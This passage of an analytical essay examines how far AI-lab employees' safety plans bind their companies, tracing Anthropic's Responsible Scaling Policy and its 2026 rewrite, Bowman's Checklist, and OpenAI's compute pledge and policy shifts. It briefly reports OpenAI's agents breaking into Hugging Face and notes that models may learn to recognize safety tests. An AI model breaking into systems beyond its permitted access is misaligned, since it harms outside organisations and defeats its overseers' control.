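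This is why even a routine disclaimer has some legal effect, although readers learn almost nothing from it about the company's views. But if Anthropic's leaders later adopted Bowman's promise as their own, his disclaimer wouldn't release them from it.

A promise also needs more than authority to be enforceable. A contract requires an exchange, and someone who reads a safety plan online has normally given the company nothing in return. Courts sometimes enforce a promise that a person reasonably relied on to their detriment, but few readers could show that they did so. Anyone who tries to enforce the RSP as a contract faces the same problem.

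A chief executive has much wider authority than a researcher. When Amodei announces that Anthropic will host embedded evaluators, outsiders can reasonably treat that as a commitment by the company, though not as an amendment to the RSP.

### What Anthropic's stock market listing changes

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, which gave investors new grounds to sue over what it says. Under US securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can claim compensation if the registration statement contained a materially false or misleading statement. The company can be liable even for an innocent mistake. Lawyers therefore check the registration statement carefully, so it is usually a better source than an employee's essay for what the company is prepared to state as fact.

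Anthropic's IPO filing also protects the company, since an investor who has read that the safeguards may fail can't easily complain that Anthropic hid the possibility. Nearly a third of its 335 pages cover risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic tells investors that it regularly makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company can't guarantee its safeguards will be adequate. Mowshowitz still thought the filing played down the danger and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem.

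If an employee's personal plan assumes that Anthropic will slow down alone, the filing is a strong reason to doubt that assumption. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic makes clear that it will bring in embedded evaluators but won't otherwise limit the pace of frontier development on its own. He also reads its core business plan as using AI to build better AI. UA.News reports that Anthropic doesn't currently expect to be able to do this safely without meaningful human oversight.

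Anthropic also had to keep the filing accurate until it sold the shares. Zinner quotes an early amendment in which the company said it "may imminently meet" its automated-research threshold. In the next amendment, on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. Legal pressure may have produced a clearer answer than the RSP alone would have, although Anthropic might have announced the decision anyway.

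Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, it must publish regular financial reports, and investors can sue over false statements that it makes knowingly or recklessly. Courts tend to treat general statements such as "we take safety seriously" as too vague to mislead anyone. The legal risk is greater if Anthropic makes a false statement about something specific, such as whether an outside reviewer has seen an unredacted report.

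Posting from a personal account doesn't necessarily protect a senior executive from legal action. In 2013 Tesla told investors to look to Elon Musk's Twitter account for company news. In 2018 Musk tweeted that he had secured funding to take Tesla private, and the Securities and Exchange Commission sued him for misleading investors. Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle, and Tesla agreed to oversee what he posted about the company. A researcher's essay on alignment is much less likely to move a share price, but Anthropic's lawyers now have more reason to read one before it is published.

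Investors who win such a case recover money they lost on their shares, but they can't use it to make Anthropic follow the RSP. A suit over the directors' duties may be slightly more promising. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against its stated mission. Delaware, where it is incorporated, lets shareholders sue over that duty if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth. Far more people can meet the $2 million threshold, but directors have wide discretion over how they balance the two.

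### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

Even when a company makes a promise officially, outsiders may dispute whether the company kept it. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people, and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The announcement came from the company and carried no personal disclaimer, so it had far more standing than anything in Bowman's *Checklist*.

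In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute." Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for more compute.

OpenAI answered that the pledge covered more than one team. That summer Altman wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told US senators that OpenAI had always meant the pledge that way. That account is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which introduced the new team and pledged the computing power to the problem the team was set up to solve.

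The two versions also differ greatly in amount. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year after the pledge, by July 2026 it would have 27 times as much as in July 2023, and 20% of the original amount would be about 0.7% of the total. Altman's 2024 wording sounds like a fifth of everything the company has. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures that would show whether it met either version, and it never defined which work counts as safety.

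## Checking whether later company decisions matched the plan

Personal safety plans tend to be even vaguer than OpenAI's pledge of computing power, since few authors expect anyone to evaluate them. But anyone can compare a dated plan with what the company did next, and that comparison is often better evidence of the plan's authority than its preface.

### How to test a dated plan

1. List the plan's goals and keep the ones an outsider could check.
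2. Decide what would count as a match for each goal before looking up what happened.
3. Find the later decision, its date, and who had the final say.
4. Ask whether someone who had never read the plan would have expected the same decision.

Sam Bowman's *Checklist* has 25 goals with their own headings, 19 for the first stage and six for the middle one. Bowman listed none for the last stage because he hoped Anthropic would have made its most important decisions by then. Some goals are nearly impossible to check, since Anthropic could, for example, build "extremely adaptive research infrastructure" without anyone outside noticing. Having tests ready before models reach a certain level is easier to check, because the company's published policies show what it promised and when.

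Choosing the criterion after seeing what the company did makes it too easy to get the answer one wants. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, recalls that colleagues disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard meant. Some thought it required preventing even a technically skilled employee with authorized access from stealing a model's weights. Others thought it didn't cover such insiders. Karnofsky thinks the stricter version was unrealistic in the time Anthropic had, and that the company probably meets the looser one. A scorer who picked a version after learning this could report either a match or a departure.

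Anyone scoring the *Checklist* in late 2026 will already know some of the results. They can take each criterion from Bowman's wording, or ask someone who hasn't followed Anthropic to write it.

Bowman's deadlines are also hard to check because he tied them to capability levels instead of dates. He wanted strong tests for ASL-4 "by the time we hit ASL-3," which happened in May 2025. His goals for ASL-4 can't be matched to a date because Anthropic dropped that tier.

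Who made the decision matters because a change the board approved is stronger evidence about the company than a project one research team started.

A match is weak evidence if everyone expected the decision anyway. Suppose the chance that Anthropic would use external safeguards was 95% if the *Checklist* was a good guide to its strategy, and 80% if the plan was only one researcher's wish list. A match then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which should barely change a reader's mind. Suppose also that the chance of publishing ASL-4 tests on time was 70% in the first case and 40% in the second. Missing that deadline has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 (30% divided by 60%). A reader who began with even odds that the plan was a good guide would end at about 37% after seeing both results, provided the two outcomes were independent in each case.

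### The *Checklist* two years later

The table applies the method to eight of Bowman's goals.

| Bowman's goal | What would count as a match | What happened by late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| External safeguards at ASL-3 | Systems outside the model do much of the work of blocking misuse | Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 and relied heavily on classifiers | Match |
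| Safety cases at ASL-4 | A written safety argument that must meet set criteria before the company goes ahead | Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which describe the risk but needn't show that it is low | Partial match |
| Interpretability good enough for strong assurances | A safety argument that would fail without the interpretability evidence | Not established | Cannot be judged |
| ASL-4 security for model weights | Protection against all but the most sophisticated state attackers, demonstrated to outsiders | Anthropic turned a similar standard into an industry recommendation in February 2026 | Departure |
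| Evaluations ready before they are needed | Published tests for ASL-4 by the time a model needs ASL-3 safeguards | Anthropic dropped this commitment in March 2025, two months before it applied ASL-3 | Departure |
| A scaling policy that works even if a skeptic runs it | The text alone makes a careless developer behave safely or fail visibly | Anthropic adopted a policy whose lead drafter rejects this aim | Departure |
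| Outside bodies that judge safety cases | A commitment to accept an outside organization's decision | Reviewers can publish their disagreement, but Anthropic still decides | Partial match |
| Methods to align substantially superhuman AI (middle stage) | A solution before such models exist | Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said in September 2026 that there was no plan yet for superintelligence | Cannot be judged yet |

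Bowman's plan matched later decisions best on external safeguards. He expected Anthropic to need classifiers, separate systems that catch harmful requests and answers. He wanted them to miss almost nothing without blocking too many harmless users. According to Karnofsky, staff had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, deal with customers who were wrongly blocked, decide on requests for exemptions, and make sure that partners selling access to the models ran the same checks. Karnofsky isn't sure all this work was worth it.

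The protections match only part of Bowman's goal, though. They mainly cover chemical and biological weapons, while Bowman wanted safeguards that could stop a model from doing serious harm even if it was trying to. The ASL-3 classifiers are weak evidence about whether such safeguards exist.

Anthropic's Risk Reports contain much of what Bowman wanted from a safety case. He also wanted evidence that the tests were reliable, since models might learn to recognize them. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its August 2026 report. The main difference is that Bowman expected a safety case to meet criteria before anyone approved the system, while Karnofsky writes that a Risk Report is simply meant to describe the current level of risk, "whatever it is."

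Anthropic's security commitments depart from the plan, though its actual defenses, which outsiders can't inspect, may be better than its policy requires. Bowman thought ASL-4 security was roughly the most Anthropic could manage without heavily interfering with its research. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to withstand state-backed attackers within about two years, except by pausing development or giving security so much priority that the effect would be similar. They may have had slightly different attackers in mind, because Bowman excluded the most sophisticated ones at this stage.

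This test measures only whether the company followed the plan, so even a match on security wouldn't have shown that the weights were safe. One commenter on the *Checklist* argued in 2024 that Anthropic would need protection against top-priority state attacks as soon as AI could greatly speed up research, which was earlier than Bowman had planned for.

The result for evaluations depends on counting only published tests, since Anthropic may have had good internal ones. But Bowman also wanted tests that would convince outsiders, ideally by producing unmistakable evidence of danger. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic applied ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. METR's disagreement with Anthropic in November 2026 over the early-warning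 threshold for automated research suggests this is still a problem.

Bowman's goal of a policy that a skeptic could safely run is the only one of his goals that a senior colleague has openly rejected. Asked why the new policy wasn't designed to improve a company where nobody valued safety, Karnofsky said he didn't think this had "ever been a good goal" for such policies. He thinks they work mostly because some people at the company take them seriously. The new policy could generously be called a partial match, because Bowman would have accepted one under which a careless developer failed in public, and a low-effort Risk Report might be embarrassing enough to count as a public failure.

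Bowman considered the lack of trusted outside judges the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic couldn't directly solve. He suggested that Anthropic commit to deferring to outside organizations once they were competent enough to fill that role. Anthropic's external reviews are a step in that direction, but METR's disagreement didn't oblige the company to change its conclusion.

Interpretability is hard to score because someone would have to show that a decision about a model depended on interpretability evidence, and good research papers alone wouldn't show that. In 2024, one critic of the *Checklist* gave mechanistic interpretability less than a 10% chance of cutting risk tenfold compared with simpler methods. The prediction is clear, but nobody outside the company could easily measure the reduction.

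The goal for superhuman AI isn't due yet. Bowman wanted developers to have "fully, perfectly" solved either alignment or a related problem, such as corrigibility (getting an AI system to accept correction), before the end of the middle stage. Hubinger's admission shows that Anthropic was far from this in September 2026. The company would depart from this part of the plan only if it built superhuman AI without first solving one of these problems.

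Scoring the table as one out of eight would be a mistake. Anthropic has certainly met some of the other 17 goals, such as staying close to the frontier, but almost anyone would have predicted that, so counting it would raise the score without giving the plan more authority. Two of the departures also come from the same decision, the February 2026 rewrite, so counting them separately would count that decision twice.

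Bowman's plan matched the safeguards Anthropic later built more closely than it matched the rules the company later imposed on itself, which is roughly what one would expect from the leader of a technical research group.

### Why a plan and a decision may agree

A match doesn't show that the author had any influence. The author may have been describing a decision the company had already made, the author may have caused the decision, or something else may have led the author and the company to the same conclusion.

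The *Checklist* matches Anthropic's later decisions on external safeguards partly because it reported existing policy. When Bowman wrote it, the scaling policy already required stronger safeguards at ASL-3, and he said he was describing how Anthropic would meet that commitment. They probably also match because anyone trying to stop people from misusing a chatbot is likely to think of monitoring it. OpenAI and Google include monitoring among their safeguards too.

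Dates help separate these explanations. If the company made the decision before the author published the plan, the plan can't have caused it, though the author may have argued for it internally. If competitors made the same decision at about the same time, a common cause is more likely. To show that the author caused the decision, a reader needs evidence from inside the company, such as a record of the author's role in drafting it.

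Why a plan matched later decisions matters more for some uses than for others. A plan that only reports decisions should be enough for a reader who wants to know Anthropic's current strategy, because the author can report decisions accurately without influencing them. But a reader who wants to know whether the author's next proposal will become policy needs to know whether the last one became policy because of the author.

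### Karnofsky's part in rewriting the RSP

Karnofsky is the best-documented example of an author who helped cause the decision he wrote about. He worked with METR on the original idea of scaling policies in 2023 and later advised Anthropic on implementing its own. He joined the company full time in January 2025, advised the Responsible Scaling Officer, and began pushing for a rewrite of the policy the following month. Anthropic released version 3.0 a year later. The same day, he published a long defense of it in which he took "significant responsibility" for the change.

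Holden Karnofsky begins his post by stating that all the views are his own and not Anthropic's. That is true, but a reader who dismissed the post as one employee's opinion would have ignored the person who knew most about why the policy had changed. *Holden Karnofsky*, a short profile from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, gives the design of the RSP as the focus of his job. His post carries weight because of that job. The same arguments might have been just as good coming from an engineer on another team, but an outsider would have learned much less from them about what Anthropic was going to do.

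Even so, Karnofsky needed the board's approval, and he calls the process "very long and effortful." If the person whose main job was the policy needed a year, a researcher with no such role would probably need longer or fail.

Anthropic might also have revised the policy without Karnofsky. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and the company had no realistic way to meet the requirements attached to them. It would have faced that pressure whoever led the drafting. Karnofsky seems to have had more influence over the form of the change, particularly the separation of industry-wide recommendations from Anthropic's own goals and risk assessments.

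His post appeared with the new policy, so its agreement with that policy doesn't show that he can predict Anthropic's decisions. But he also said Anthropic was aiming for regular outside reviews well before the policy would require them, which can be checked against later events. METR's review of the August 2026 Risk Report is consistent with that aim, since by Anthropic's own assessment no model had yet crossed the threshold at which a review is required.

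### How OpenAI's staff influenced its political positions

At OpenAI in 2026, the pressure came from many employees rather than one well-placed author. Much of it concerned Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that opposes candidates who want stricter AI regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna promised the group $50 million and gave half of it, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026).

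Staff raised their concerns with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, at a tense meeting in May, which an employee described in Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Staff wanted the company to clarify its relationship with Leading the Future. OpenAI did so on June 1 in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). The statement, which Gizmodo quotes, describes the Brockmans' involvement as "in a personal capacity, not on behalf of the company."

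Researchers put the same disclaimer on their safety plans, and here too it left some questions open. Transformer reported that Lehane had given advice when the group was being set up, and that the head of an affiliated nonprofit had named OpenAI as one of his funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future denied that the company had given any money. Several employees were pleased with the statement anyway, including one who planned to show it to congressional staff.

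Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, draws on internal Slack messages and credits the staff with Brockman's retreat. In a June message that Yildirim reproduces from The New York Times, Brockman wrote that he felt "terrible" that the group had become a distraction "for people here." He had "no plans to donate more at this time." The Times reported in September that he wouldn't give the remaining $25 million.

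This is good evidence that the employees mattered, because Brockman mentioned them in private at the time. Some events that might otherwise explain the decision happened too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and more than 100 Democratic campaign staffers urged their party to reject the group's money in September. But the group had already attracted much public criticism by June, and Brockman was worried that it was reflecting badly on the company.

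Brockman's change of mind also had limited effects. He had already given the group $25 million, and Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported in October that the group was spending millions to influence at least 48 congressional races. If the money was personal, as OpenAI maintains, his decision didn't change company policy.

OpenAI changed its position on legislation in Illinois. In April it supported a bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded AI companies from much of their liability for catastrophes. A critic told Fortune (2026) that companies would get "near total protection from liability" in return for very little. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the bill's approach as a way to reduce serious risks while letting people use the technology.

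By mid-May OpenAI had disowned the liability shield. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) quotes testimony from OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer, who said the company had been silent on that provision and some people had mistaken its silence for support. OpenAI also endorsed SB 315, a much stronger bill that Anthropic supported too. The governor signed it in July, making Illinois the first state to require outside audits of large frontier developers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

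Transformer points out that the change came within weeks of employees complaining about the earlier bill. The timing suggests that the complaints may have contributed, but outside experts had also criticized the bill in April, so OpenAI had reasons to change its position even if its staff had said nothing.

In August, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, the state's AI safety law, that would require companies to notify any organization whose protected systems their models had broken into (Fortune, 2026). The request looks like a response to the Hugging Face break-in. The petition on pacing followed the same incident, so the break-in may have prompted both staff and executives to act.

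On September 9 the company endorsed four more California bills. One would set up a process for approving independent organizations to assess AI risks, and another would regulate AI auditors. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that OpenAI hadn't previously endorsed some of the four and had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities." The legislature had already passed all four, so the endorsements could influence only whether the governor signed them.

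Employees told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. A company spokesperson replied that OpenAI has a lot of internal debate, but that "what ultimately drives our policy positions is what we're seeing in our own technology." Sources close to the companies attributed the shift to executives adapting to political backlash and trying to shape rules they now saw as inevitable.

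OpenAI's explanation fits its decision in California better than its decision in Illinois. It endorsed the four California bills about a week after announcing that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It abandoned the Illinois liability shield more than three months before that announcement, and Niedermeyer testified that the cause was a misunderstanding, not a change in the technology. Staff pressure therefore seems more likely to have mattered in Illinois than in California, though the evidence that it did is weaker in both states than for Brockman's donation.

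Some evidence of the employees' influence comes from people who disliked it. A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, though a White House official called the company an incredible partner. An OpenAI investor said AI chief executives have to embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. If the investor is right, staff could have changed the company's position without persuading anyone, because executives feared losing them.

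None of this shows OpenAI adopting a researcher's personal safety plan. The employees pressed the company in meetings and Slack messages, and some gave more than $200,000 in total to a rival super PAC. The closest link to a signed text is in Lehane's post, which cites Astra's capabilities and an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as reasons for faster action on policy. Pachocki's essay may have helped persuade the company, or he and Lehane may both have been reacting to Astra. Either way, Lehane would have been less likely to cite the same essay from a junior researcher.

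## How employees' assurances about pausing compared with Anthropic's policy

Bowman's *Checklist* and other statements by Anthropic employees gave many outsiders the impression that the RSP would force the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew most of that commitment. The case is a good test of how reliable employees' assurances are, because several of the assurances are in writing and Anthropic keeps the old versions of the policy online.

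### The 2023 pause commitment

The first version of the RSP took effect on September 19, 2023. Its second page committed Anthropic, in bold type, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Scaling meant making models more capable, whether with more computing power or better algorithms.

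The company set out how a pause would come about. It would test for dangerous capabilities every three months, and also each time a model's effective compute (a measure that counts better training methods as well as computing power) grew fourfold. It aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger them at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model that just missed triggering a test would have almost four times as much effective compute at the next one, and would still need about 1.5 times that amount to become dangerous.

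Anthropic's policy said that if a model triggered a test before the next level of security was ready, the company would stop training and investigate. If the test turned out to be too cautious, Anthropic could resume after writing new tests and amending the policy. Otherwise it would wait until the security was in place. If the model was already past the danger level, executives would lock down its weights and decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

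Later in the policy, Anthropic reserved the right to amend it with its board's approval. Anthropic expected most changes to be "incremental," such as adding a new safety level. It could imagine substantially loosening the policy only in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to stop it.

A footnote made the policy look even stricter. Anthropic would not count other companies' models as part of the background risk when it judged how much danger a model added. It reasoned that a catastrophic risk from another company's model didn't make it acceptable for Anthropic's to pose one.

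METR had proposed a wider exception than Anthropic's emergency exception when it introduced the idea of scaling policies. A developer could keep scaling if other companies' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and it had exhausted other ways to prevent that. It would have to tell its staff, board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for responsible scaling policies, Anthropic said it was adopting its RSP unilaterally and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". Employees who stressed the pause were therefore repeating the company's own emphasis.

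### What employees told outsiders

That autumn, a critic complained on LessWrong that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, for how long, or what would let it continue. Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. He quoted the sentence in bold and listed what Anthropic had to do for ASL-3 models, such as protecting the weights from thieves without state backing.

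Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that the security requirements were a checklist Anthropic could complete whenever it wanted. He couldn't see how they would ever stop a company that wanted to keep scaling. Hubinger conceded that this was a "relatively weak commitment" to pausing, but maintained that Anthropic had committed to pause under certain circumstances. He thought there was a reasonable chance that the security requirements would lead to a pause. Habryka opened a prediction market on the question, and according to Zvi Mowshowitz, the market probability was about zero by April 2026.

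Bowman's "we pause" in the September 2024 *Checklist* fairly summarized the rule then in force but left out Anthropic's right to change that rule. The company replaced that version of the policy six weeks later.

In private, employees apparently went further. Habryka reports that they told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus was bound so that he couldn't give in to the Sirens. Some said Anthropic was aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't.

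Habryka gave this account after the 2026 rewrite, and outsiders can't check what people told him in private. But Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, broadly supports his account. Thomas wrote that much of the 2023 text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they proved to be. He thought this showed poor judgment, including his own. He and Habryka exempt Holden Karnofsky, who they say had been consistent about it.

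### The exception for competitors

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on October 15, 2024. By version 2.2, in May 2025, Anthropic had added more steps before a pause. If a model needed ASL-3 protections that weren't ready, the company could first use simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those weren't adequate, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, though it expected to do so rarely. It would still pause the training of any model at least as capable as that one until the ASL-3 security standard was in place.

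A footnote to section 7.1.7, on amendments, also contained a much wider escape clause than the one from 2023. The table compares the two with version 3.0.

| Version | When Anthropic could loosen its safeguards because of others | What it had to do in return |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | A clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe, and AI would help in the defense | Consult governments and explain the decision publicly as far as possible |
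| 2.2 (2025) | Another frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and posed a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate |
| 3.0 (2026) | No exception needed in most cases, because the strictest safeguards are recommendations to the whole industry | Explain in a Risk Report how its models compare with competitors' and why it is going ahead |

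Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only if the danger came from something like a hostile government. By version 2.2, an ordinary competitor with weak safeguards was enough. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, which is close to the excuse it had rejected in 2023.

The changelog entries for versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 don't mention the new exception, so a reader who relied on Anthropic's summaries would have missed it. In the entry for version 2.0, Anthropic describes the update as "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. At the top of version 2.1, in March 2025, Anthropic again described the RSP as a public commitment to that effect.

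By mid-2025, some employees knew that the commitment to pause might not last. Karnofsky had begun pushing for a rewrite in February 2025, and Thomas recalls that staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January. Employees could properly describe the policy in force while debating its replacement, but one who assured an outsider at that time that Anthropic would pause, without mentioning the debate, would have left out something the outsider needed to know.

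### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic no longer promised that, whatever its competitors did, it would hold back its models until it had made them safe enough by its own standard. It kept narrower promises to delay if it has a clear lead or if every relevant competitor has strong safeguards.

Anthropic's new policy is relevant to whether outsiders had misread the old one. It says the previous policy had committed Anthropic to keep risk acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same." Williams and Freund also read the first RSP as a commitment to pause if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic's description leaves out the escape clause in version 2, so in this respect the company described its old promise as stricter than it was.

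Anthropic said it amended its policy because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, it argued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen," so it used its ordinary power to amend the policy rather than the escape clause, which required a dangerous competitor.

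In its announcement, Anthropic named three difficulties: tests had proved too ambiguous to show clearly when a model passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the company might be unable to meet the requirements for later levels on its own. For example, RAND says its highest standard for protecting model weights isn't currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined the later levels so they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

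Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn. He said it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors were "blazing ahead."

### The case for the rewrite

Karnofsky mainly argues that the old commitments were making Anthropic's safety work worse. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, the RSP would require a pause that could badly damage the company. He felt enormous pressure to find that its models hadn't crossed a threshold, or that its safeguards would soon be good enough. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he didn't want its risk assessments to depend on resisting that pressure.

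He also thought the targets were too distant to motivate anyone. Staff could either pursue projects that might produce extraordinary security but would probably waste effort, or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline didn't arrive soon. Karnofsky compares this to running five kilometers, where he gets a better time by aiming for a personal record than for the world record.

A substantial voluntary pause was never one of his core aims for scaling policies. He wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards, test practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks. His writing from 2023 mostly supports this. He said then that he would have the whole world pause if it were up to him, and he hoped that scaling policies would build broad support for conditional pauses that governments could then enforce.

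Karnofsky doubts that a pause by Anthropic alone would alarm politicians into acting. He expects a long period in which the company can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous. Stopping then could make Anthropic look deluded and help its competitors raise money. He can imagine circumstances in which it should stop anyway, but he doesn't trust himself to define them in advance.

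Karnofsky disclosed in 2023 that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in the company through her. These ties are a reason to check his arguments carefully, particularly the claim that pausing would do little good, but they don't explain why he would admit that Anthropic had given a false impression.

Bowman defended the rewrite too. He described it as an attempt to find out which firm commitments have the most leverage now that the prospects for policy and coordination are worse than Anthropic had expected. "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point, which is sad," he wrote. He thought the new promises, which let outsiders verify more about risks and safeguards, still carried some weight. Habryka answered that a company can't experiment with firm commitments, because a commitment it may drop after the experiment isn't firm.

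### The case against it

Mowshowitz accepts that if Anthropic wasn't going to keep the old rule, it was right to announce the change early, and he thanks the company for doing so. But he objects to what replaced it. He expects Anthropic to release models almost regardless of which safeguards are ready, and to cite less careful competitors as the reason. He also fears that other companies will now be less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

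Nobody outside Anthropic could enforce the RSP, so the prospect of public anger was what deterred the company from breaking it. That anger depended on people treating the policy as sacred, which frustrated Karnofsky. He hopes that embarrassment over missed Roadmap goals will work instead, but a company can explain away a missed goal more easily than a broken promise.

Mowshowitz also argues against Karnofsky using Karnofsky's own finding that legislators are much more willing to require what companies already do. If so, a company that stops promising to pause makes it harder to pass a law that requires pausing.

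Another critic objected that Anthropic treats political will as something it can't change. The company's leaders influence what politicians and the public consider possible, and the critic thought that Dario Amodei had used his influence to make a pause seem unrealistic. If Anthropic can't be careful unless other companies are too, the critic argued, it should say so as loudly as it can. Karnofsky did write that "we can't leave this up to the companies," but one reader complained that he had buried the line two-thirds of the way through a very long post.

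Chris Painter of METR liked the new emphasis on published risk assessments, but he worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment setting off an alarm.

Some of the strongest critics don't think Anthropic should have paused to honor the old policy. Habryka called it unworkable and said Anthropic was right to abandon it, but should never have published it and should still answer for breaking its word. Both sides can be right, because the arguments for the rewrite are mostly about its consequences, while much of the anger is about the promise.

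### Whether it was a broken promise

Hubinger says people have misunderstood his 2023 comments. He was answering someone who claimed that the RSP didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. The text did make that clear, and he hadn't said that the company would never change it. Thomas agrees that critics took the best-known quotation out of context.

Habryka replied that the text left out the most important condition, which was whether Anthropic's leaders still thought pausing was a good idea when the time came. If they didn't, they could change the rule. In his view, a company hasn't committed to pause at a given point if it can withdraw the commitment before reaching that point.

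I think Hubinger's defense is partly right. It holds for his claim that the conditions were clear, and he had openly conceded that the commitment was weak. It doesn't fully hold for his claim that Anthropic "has already committed to a scaling pause under certain circumstances," because most readers would take that as a prediction that the company would pause. He has since said that people should put less faith in scaling policies, because his own case for them depended on governments turning them into law.

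Karnofsky says he has seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what and who made important decisions because of those promises. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher at the University of Cambridge, alleged that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were considering stricter ones. Thomas granted that the RSP had played some role in recruitment. He rejected the last allegation, arguing that the voluntary rules were meant to make laws more likely.

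Anthropic doesn't seem to have trained a model in breach of the pause rule. It applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and amended the policy before any model clearly reached a level the company couldn't handle. The best written evidence of a broken promise is the company's 2023 passage on amendments, which told readers to expect incremental changes and a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency. Anthropic loosened the policy substantially in 2026 without such an emergency. Karnofsky says he would never have agreed that only the details would change, but he didn't work at Anthropic when it published that passage.

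He also objects to the idea that Anthropic can revise its commitments at any time, because this rewrite took a year. Anthropic then issued four more versions within five months. Those revisions may have been minor, but readers can't count on the process being slow.

Anthropic has slowed down at least once since withdrawing the commitment, when it delayed training its next model from November 2026 to January. In April Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if the company paused for an extended period at significant cost. A delay of about two months may not qualify, but it shows that Anthropic could still pause without the commitment. The company's leaders made the decision, as Habryka had said they would for any pause.

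### The earlier dispute about advancing the frontier

Some of the people who felt misled in 2026 had had a similar experience with Anthropic before. In its early years, the company gave several people the impression that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, meaning it wouldn't release a model better than any its competitors had released.

Dustin Moskovitz, an early Anthropic investor, reportedly believed that this was an explicit policy. The pseudonymous writer Gwern recalls discussing it with Amodei in October 2022. Gwern left the conversation thinking that Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for others to move first. Nishad Singh, a former executive at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which also invested early, reportedly had the same impression.

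For a while Anthropic acted accordingly. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but held it back from release, and Claude 2 was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the frontier, and it has done so repeatedly since.

When a LessWrong writer raised this with several Anthropic employees, some said it had never been an explicit commitment, only the company's strategy at the time. The writer thought Moskovitz and Gwern might have read too much into what they heard, or Amodei might have expressed himself badly, changed his mind, or been deliberately vague or dishonest. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. Gwern's account is detailed, but it gives only one side of a private conversation, and Moskovitz's comment survives only because other people quoted it.

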